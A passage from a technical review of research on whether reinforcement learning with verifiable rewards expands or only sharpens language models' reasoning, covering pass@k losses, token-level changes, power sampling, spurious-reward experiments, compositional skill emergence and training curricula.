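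*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves, in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. At the lower end of that range, 98.4% of groups of eight answers contain no success, and at the upper end 43% contain none. Such groups do no direct harm under GRPO, but updates on easier problems keep changing the shared weights, and the rare solution may become too improbable to sample before training reinforces it.

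Whether a model stops solving a problem after RL does not depend only on how rarely it solved the problem before. Yang found two AIME problems that the starting model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, ProRL-1.5B solved the first problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. The results were almost identical in each half of the samples, so the difference was not due to luck.

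Exact reweighting, as the formula for the KL-penalised optimum describes it, would have treated the two problems alike. Yang explains the difference with a version of the formula in which training also sharpens the distribution, raising every base probability to a power greater than 1. This favours whatever is already common. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 10% on each of two problems. On the first, the other 90% goes to a single wrong solution, while on the second it is spread evenly over 90 wrong ones. Squaring all the probabilities and then multiplying the correct solution's weight by 10 gives

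$$\frac{10\times0.1^2}{10\times0.1^2+0.9^2}\approx 11\%,\qquad \frac{10\times0.1^2}{10\times0.1^2+90\times0.01^2}\approx 92\%.$$

The common wrong solution almost cancels the reward's effect on the first problem. With stronger sharpening, the correct solution would be rarer than before training.

The problems that the trained models could no longer solve fit this explanation. They made up only 2% to 3% of those the starting models could solve, but they accounted for the whole loss at large k. Over 99% of the trained models' answers to them finished normally, and the answers repeatedly gave the same wrong result, often the starting model's most common one. The trained models had in effect lost the ability to solve most of these problems, since they failed even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

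RL helped with hard problems on average, but it made a few of them nearly impossible for the model. Among problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the trained model was typically two to seven times as likely to solve those it could still solve.

### Whether training can avoid the loss

Chen and colleagues argue that most RLVR updates go to problems that no longer need them, if the aim is a high pass@k. The derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate is

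$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each sample, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, the derivative is 256 when p is zero and almost zero when p is 1/8. One success in a group of eight samples therefore suggests that pass@256 on that problem is already close to 1. Further updates can't raise it much, but they keep shifting probability toward the most common solutions.

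In one training run, test accuracy had nearly stopped improving after five epochs. Another 15 epochs raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping training early avoided much of the drop in pass@256.

They also trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so they gave each wrong answer a fixed negative reward. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A less extreme version, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves often. The table compares it with ordinary policy-gradient training.

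| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, gated | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, ordinary RL | Pass@256, gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Gated training kept most of the gain in accuracy without lowering pass@256, although the best competing method's first-attempt accuracy was about two points higher on several benchmarks. The large AIME gain was three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's. Training can therefore avoid lowering pass@256, but these results are little evidence that it enables the model to solve more problems overall. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

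Zhou protects rare solutions by applying a KL penalty only to problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts, and using ordinary GRPO on the rest. Over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k compared with GRPO alone. The method cannot find solutions that the base model lacks. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) instead steer training towards weights where small changes have little effect on performance. They report higher pass@256 with no loss of accuracy.

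Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that some loss is unavoidable. Liu's mathematical model treats a policy as a mixture of strategies that all problems share. Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the other 30%, while strategy B does the reverse. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a 50% chance of solving any given problem in one attempt. Using A 80% of the time raises average accuracy to 62%, but the model then solves each of B's problems only 20% of the time. By three attempts per problem (k = 3), the original model solves 87.5% of problems on average, compared with 84.1% for the model that favors A.

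Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, raising pass@1 must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. The pass@k curves then cross if the hardest problems depend on strategies that are worse than average overall. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting towards it does not lower the chance of solving any of them. The gated results are consistent with the theorem, because average pass@256 can hold steady while success falls on individual problems.

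How far the theorem applies to real models depends on how specialised their strategies are, which Liu does not measure. The proof also assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, not the strategy's success rate on each problem. If RL makes a strategy more reliable, or combines two strategies into one that solves both sets of problems, the model may improve on some problems without getting worse on others.

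## What changes in a model's outputs after reinforcement learning

Pass@k does not show how a model's answers have changed. If RL only selects among things the base model already does, it should change few of the model's choices, the new choices should already be fairly probable under the base model, and it should be possible to get the same improvement without RL.

### How many tokens change

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on MATH-500. The base model wrote a solution by always picking its most probable token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the RL-trained model would have picked given the same preceding text.

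| Base model and RL algorithm | Different token, within the base model's top five | Different token, outside its top five | Average rank of the new token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

When reinforcement learning changed which token the model produced, the new token was usually the base model's second most likely. Most changes came at positions where the base model's probability was spread more evenly over possible next tokens, with entropy about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Akgül and colleagues' counts include a few new tokens outside the base model's top five, although they claim there are none.

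Changing a few tokens can still make a large difference to the whole answer. If a solution depends on 12 choices and the base model makes each with 20% probability, it would make all 12 only about once in 240 million attempts.

Akgül and colleagues then generated text with the base model, replacing its token with the RL model's wherever the two differed. Accuracy necessarily matched the RL model's exactly, because both models always picked their most probable token, so the procedure reproduces the RL model's own answer. In their more informative control experiment, replacing the same tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20 did not improve accuracy.

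In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the replacement test whose result was not guaranteed. They used the RL model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. They tested this on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each, using Qwen3-4B-Base as the base model.

| How the answers were written | Accuracy |
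| --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models' first choices differ | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the RL model's token wherever they differ | 18.44% |
| RL model | 19.32% |

Replacing about 4% of the tokens in the base model's answers with the RL model's choices recovered about 90% of the RL model's gain. All of these answers began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The replacements also increased the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, because each one affected everything the base model wrote after it.

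The RL model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.48%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the replacements were changes to ordinary words. The gains came from making the right change at the right place, which no rule the researchers tried could do.

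Both studies find that RL changes roughly 1% to 4% of tokens, but they draw different conclusions. Akgül and colleagues argue that the base model already has the necessary reasoning paths and only needs to commit to the right one. Zhang and colleagues stress that the base model does not make these choices itself. Using its own top token at the same positions brought little benefit, and its uncertainty can identify where to intervene but not which token to write. Both can be right, because a token can be among the base model's top five without being the one it would normally write. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish that RL created new reasoning paths.

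With 256 attempts per problem, their hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, but the lead over the RL model probably is not. Most of RL's gain in accuracy therefore does not seem to require losing variety or pass@k at large k, though the hybrid has to run both models at every token.

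### Where the new behaviour comes from

Controlling what a model has learned before RL helps trace a behaviour to its source. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did this with arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

Suppose the steps are to add 3 and then multiply by 4. An evaluation problem gives the starting number, say 5, and asks for the result, which is 32, or 10 modulo 11. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. The forward method follows the steps in order, which is easy for evaluation, but using it for inversion requires solving an equation. The backward method undoes the steps, starting with the last, which suits inversion.

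The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps. They trained one version on only the forward method, another on only the backward method, and a third on a random mixture of both. They then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows accuracy (%) on new six- to nine-step problems.

| Methods in the SFT data | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL |
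| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

Within about 40 training steps, the model that could use both methods learned to use the forward one for evaluation and the backward one for inversion. The models that could use only one method never learned the other, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge in any version.

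Selection does not explain every gain in the table. The backward-only model had only one method, yet RL raised its accuracy on inversion problems from 38.9% to 96.0% by making that method reliable on longer problems than the demonstrations contained. This required hard training problems, since RL on problems with two to five steps lowered the same score to 25.6%. In a further experiment, RL extended the model's ability to solve chains of linked problems only if the SFT data already contained short chains.

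RL had little opportunity to discover a method in this experiment. There are only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9% of the time. The forward-only model's 11% accuracy on inversion is barely better, so many of its rewards probably went to lucky guesses. The model with both methods could already reach nearly perfect accuracy by choosing between them. The study shows that selection can produce very large gains, but it covers one small model, an artificial task, and methods that the researchers had taught the model.

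In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for new behaviour inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the base model and all its RL checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training.

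In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. To test whether such features caused the improvement, the researchers strengthened them in the pre-RL model.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
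| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL more than tripled accuracy on the score used for the reward. It added only about 3 points, well within the margin of error, when scoring ignored format. A much longer run raised format-independent accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL eventually improved more than presentation. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the RL model needed for arithmetic, but strengthening those features in the base model recovered only a small part of RL's gain.

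They also tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that RL had fixed. Using another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose its most probable token but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

These problems were too easy to show whether RL can go beyond the base model. The base model already solved them in 23.5% of single random attempts on average, so it was likely to succeed within 64 attempts. One failed attempt is also weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem. A stronger test would use problems that the base model fails hundreds of times, like those that Chen and colleagues tracked during RLVR.

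### Getting the improvement without reinforcement learning

The simplest substitute for RL is a better prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what the base model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, such examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far below the 61.4% it reached after RL.

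Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match RL by changing only how they sampled from the base model. If RL sharpens the base model's distribution, then sampling from a sharpened distribution should have a similar effect. They defined the target as

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)^\alpha},$$

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. The formula contains no reward, so it can help only if the base model tends to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones.

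Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, while another leads to three answers with 20% each. Raising the answers' probabilities to the power α = 2 gives weights of 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the most probable answer rises to 57%. Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to the opening words first. Their probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 become weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so the most probable answer falls to 31%.

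Computing the sum over all possible answers is impossible, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version or returns to the old one. The more probable the new version is under the sharpened distribution, the more likely it is to be kept, with a correction for how easily the model proposes each version.
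4. After ten such revisions, the model writes another block and the process repeats. Later revisions can still change earlier blocks.

If the proposals came directly from the base model at its normal temperature, the chance of accepting a version half as probable as the current one would be (1/2)^(α−1), or 12.5% at α = 4. Accepting some less probable versions keeps the procedure from getting stuck. With enough revisions, the results follow the sharpened distribution.

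The table compares this method, called power sampling, with GRPO trained on problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
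| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 without training or checking answers. But lowering the temperature alone achieved two-thirds of GRPO's gain, which suggests that ordinary sampling is a poor baseline for measuring what RL adds. Power sampling also beat GRPO by a large margin on Phi-3.5, but this is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO had barely changed that model's maths score and had lowered its score on the HumanEval coding test.

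Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses a different algorithm to target the same sharpened distribution and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied Karan and Du's method, power sampling, to three other base models. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain, partly because they measured that gain from a stronger baseline, sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening therefore seems to reproduce much of RL's effect on easier problems, where the most probable answers are often right, but not on hard ones.

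Akgül and colleagues' substitute, ReasonMaxxer, does use an answer check. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, and the researchers keep 50 that have both right and wrong solutions. Training then makes tokens from right solutions more probable and tokens from wrong ones less probable, but only where the base model was uncertain. Elsewhere, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

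This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%, at an estimated cost of $5. Two public RL versions of the same model scored 41.0% and 48.5%, and cost an estimated $600 and $6,300 to train. The method needed wrong solutions as well as right ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 50.2% on MATH-500, but only 39.8% when trained on right solutions alone. The better RL model scored 49.6%.

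Akgül and colleagues call the method RL-free, but it uses the same reward and normalised advantage as GRPO, without fresh sampling during training. The results suggest that a single batch of the base model's graded answers can contain enough information to match some RL runs. In Chaudhry's arithmetic experiment, by contrast, training on the base model's correct answers fell well short of GRPO. Some of Akgül and colleagues' comparisons may also be unfair to RL. One RL model scored 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5.0% on the AMC 2023 competition, where its base model scored 21.6%, so the test settings may not have suited it.

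### Improvement from random and wrong rewards

If the base model already has most of the ability, even a bad reward might bring some of it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The next table gives the change in its accuracy on MATH-500.

| What training rewarded | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
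| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. Even for the Qwen model, the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the consistent effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Without clipping, the average policy gradient would be zero, because a reward independent of the answer is as likely to reinforce each answer as to discourage it. Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 stops gaining at 0.06. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit only at 1.08, and since no probability can exceed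 1, clipping never stops its rise. On average, this favours whatever the model already does often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pre-training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the prompt template, which had lowered its score before RL. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the outcome of random-reward training depended on the starting model and on whether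 the prompt contained a maths instruction, even when the question was a string of random tokens.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same research team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4%. A training method that raises this model's accuracy by 20 points may therefore have taught it very little.

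Much of the evidence that RL only selects has the problem that it comes from Qwen models. Krishnamurthy's and Du's teams used only Qwen models, and the other studies used mostly Qwen models. If a model has a lot of unused ability, RL and its substitutes will both perform well and seem to do the same thing. The results would then reflect Qwen's pre-training more than the limits of RL. Testing other model families helps. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and found that replacing a few tokens still recovered 86.5% of RL's gain on MATH-500, while power sampling recovered 26.7%. Training with random rewards would also show how much of a gain depends on rewarding correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards produced stable improvement on problems the Qwen model could not have seen before.

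## Whether reinforcement learning can build new skills from old ones

RL can make a model better at choosing between methods it already uses. Showing that RL has produced a new method is harder, because the starting model gives every answer some probability. In practice, a skill counts as new if the starting model almost never shows it, even in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the trained model shows it within a few attempts on problems it has not trained on. If the starting model already showed the skill once in 50 attempts, RL has made an old skill more reliable.

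The hard case is composition, or combining steps the model already knows into a new solution. Suppose a problem takes five steps. The model carries out each step perfectly when told which one to take, but on its own picks the right step only 10% of the time. It then solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so only about one in 6,250 groups of 16 answers contains a success. More practice on the individual steps would not help, because the model has already mastered them.

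Practice on two-step chains could help. The model gets these right 1% of the time, so about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If RL on short chains raises the chance of picking the right step to 50%, the model would solve five-step problems 3% of the time. About 40% of groups would then contain a success, and training could move on to them. At 90% per step, the model would solve 59% of five-step problems without any training on them. The calculation assumes that a model that learns to choose steps well in short chains will also do so in long ones.

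### Combining known functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested composition with functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, then g(f(cat)) is "tacc". When the model had learned the functions separately, RL taught it to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in its RL training. The published data include 500,000 RL training problems at each of levels 1 and 2, and a test set at level 8. The level appears to be the number of functions in a chain.

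The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task. The model had to be able to do that task's individual steps, but it needed no RL on combining them. Yuan and colleagues saw neither kind of generalisation when they trained on the same data by next-token prediction.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that this experiment started from a large pre-trained model. Its pre-training data may have contained many examples of applying one operation after another, in which case RL could have amplified the model's existing tendency to combine operations.

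Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL extended chains of linked problems only if the SFT data already contained short chains, even though the model could solve the individual parts. They note that this finding is in tension with the string-function result. Frequent lucky guesses in their task may explain some of the difference.

In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on individual maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models nearly always failed problems that required two of them together. The training data left out such problems, so RL never rewarded the models for combining the skills. Accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy also stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although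 training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

### Problems just beyond the pre-training data

To know what a model has already seen, researchers have to control its pre-training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. Difficulty is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution, and pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

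The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a test solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which excluded lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of how many operations the training problems had. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gain disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

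Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting findings about RL. Yue and colleagues, who found that base models caught up with RL-trained models at large k, tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily. Studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that models had rarely seen.

Another experiment pre-trained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one story setting but only two-operation problems in a second, and varied the second setting's share of the data. RL then used both settings equally, at all difficulties. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL did not transfer the model's ability to it. With 1%, the model improved even on 20-operation problems in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

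These are clear gains at a fixed number of attempts, but the new problems were longer chains of operations the model already knew, so RL did not have to find a different kind of solution. A model that fails a problem 128 times could also have a success rate of up to about 2%, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally.

### Learning shortcuts that no demonstration contained

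Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task in which RL had to produce a kind of step absent from pre-training. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings under fixed rules. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the network can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pre-training examples applied only one rule per step, in both directions, and each step started from the previous result.

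Then, during RL, the model received a long string and a target letter. It earned a reward of 1 if it wrote a properly formatted series of steps ending in that letter, and 0 otherwise. On the easiest problems, the ordinary solution fitted within the 256-token limit. Each higher level needed one more step than the level below, so above the first level a model had to find a shorter route.

The pre-trained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 10 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After GRPO, it solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included nothing above level 3.

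Because the rules were known, the researchers could check every step the model wrote. At first, RL made ordinary steps more reliable. After about 5,000 training iterations, the model increasingly used macros, which combine several successive steps into one, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". By about iteration 12,500, macros were more common than ordinary steps, and most of them reused macros from earlier in training. The model also learned to apply separate rules to different parts of a string in a single step.

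RFT on the same prompts improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. RFT explored enough to produce many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The reward did not check whether each step followed the rules, so an answer with an invalid step could still succeed, and RFT would then train the model to imitate the whole answer.

GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt. Suppose n of G answers succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO's push towards that step is roughly proportional to

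$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k_+}{n}-\frac{k_-}{G-n}\right).$$

If an invalid step appears in two of four successes (50%) and nine of twelve failures (75%), GRPO makes the step less likely, while RFT trains the model to repeat it. The difference comes from training on small groups over many rounds.

Whether macros emerged also depended on the pre-training data. They appeared earlier and more often when the data contained runs of several shortening steps. A model trained on about as many shortening steps, but with fewer in succession, did much worse. RL therefore built macros from sequences the model had already been trained on, even though the pre-training data contained no macros.

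The pre-trained model failed the hard problems partly because its usual solution did not fit within the length limit, and it might have solved some of them with more tokens. RL taught it a shorter procedure, which is a new skill in one sense. But the experiment does not show that RL can teach a model to solve problems for which it has no workable method at any length.

To see whether a larger model would behave the same way, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers within 128 tokens.

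The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro and had no invalid steps.

The next table shows four macros, none of which appeared in the SFT data. X and Y can be any expression. The symbols ⊕, ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "exclusive or", "and", "or" and "not".

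| Macro | Needed during RL | Test circuits where the model applied it correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not memorised particular strings. It also learned a macro that training never required, but that macro works like the first two, by removing a part that always has the same value. The last macro relies on a different principle, and the model never used it. Qwen3-4B's pre-training data probably included Boolean algebra, and the disguised names make that knowledge harder, but not impossible, to use.

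### Problems that a model fails hundreds of times

Experiments on ordinary language models lack this control over pre-training but use more realistic problems. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that, with long enough training, RL can find strategies that the base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling.

That claim depends on the choice of tasks. The ProRL model fell behind its starting model in Yang's tests on competition maths, whereas Wu and colleagues discussed gains on puzzles such as graph colouring. If base models have seen few such puzzles, then, judging by the word-problem experiments, RL should bring gains on them but little or no expansion on familiar maths. Testing on many unfamiliar puzzles could then make RL seem to expand a model's abilities more generally than it does, although the improvement on those puzzles would still be real.

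Tracking individual problems gives more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues studied overtraining in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found 265 problems on three held-out benchmarks that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of RL, the model solved 70 of these at least once in 256 new attempts. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

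Many of the gains could be luck. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem has not changed, and two batches of 256 answers contain c correct ones in total. The probability that all c fall in the second batch is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}\approx\frac{1}{2^c}.$$

This is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. Of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2, 43 had only one correct answer and three had five or more. Across all six checkpoints, 11 problems had five or more correct answers at least once. Chance could explain some of these too, since each of the 265 problems had six opportunities, one per checkpoint. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

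In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to measure its difficulty, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model to problems it solved rarely or not at all, and ran GRPO on problems in a selected range of difficulty.

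The starting models failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved. This training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

This result cannot be attributed to RL alone, because the teacher's solutions may have shown the models new methods. The paper compares the full procedure with the starting models and ordinary RLVR, but not with SFT alone on the same solutions. Some starting scores also look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 5 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME in 256 attempts, which suggests that a length limit or a formatting problem hid part of its ability. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, 63.9% in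 one table and 46.1% in another.

### How learning starts without early successes

GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers that are all wrong, but the problem can still become solvable later if something else produces the first success, which may simply take more attempts. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, a group of eight answers still contains no success 87% of the time. A problem with no correct answers in one epoch may therefore get one in another. If the chance of a success within 256 attempts is only 50%, a run with eight answers in each of 20 epochs has a 35% chance of finding one, even if the model does not improve in the meantime.

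Improvement on other problems can raise these odds because all answers depend on the same weights. Cai and colleagues give the probability that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones as

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G,$$

where p is the success rate. With groups of eight, it is 0.8% when p is 0.1%, about 8% when p is 1%, and 57% when p is 10%. At low success rates, a tenfold improvement on a hard problem thus makes useful groups almost ten times as frequent.

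A curriculum uses this by ordering the training problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves when given many. They also suggest repeating the selection during training, because as the model improves it may start to solve problems that were too hard at the start.

Training can also penalise groups of samples in which every answer is wrong, and Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 this way. Eight wrong answers don't show that a problem is beyond the model, which may still solve it occasionally, so some of their gain may have come from making rare solutions more likely.

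If none of these routes produces a success, demonstrations, hints or tools can provide one. Another option is mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL that continues next-token training on more specialised data. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems.

### Where more training stops helping

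Even a successful RL run eventually levels off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied how performance grows with computation, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the study describes the reward r after an amount of computation C with the curve

$$r(C)=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

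where r₀ is the reward before training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

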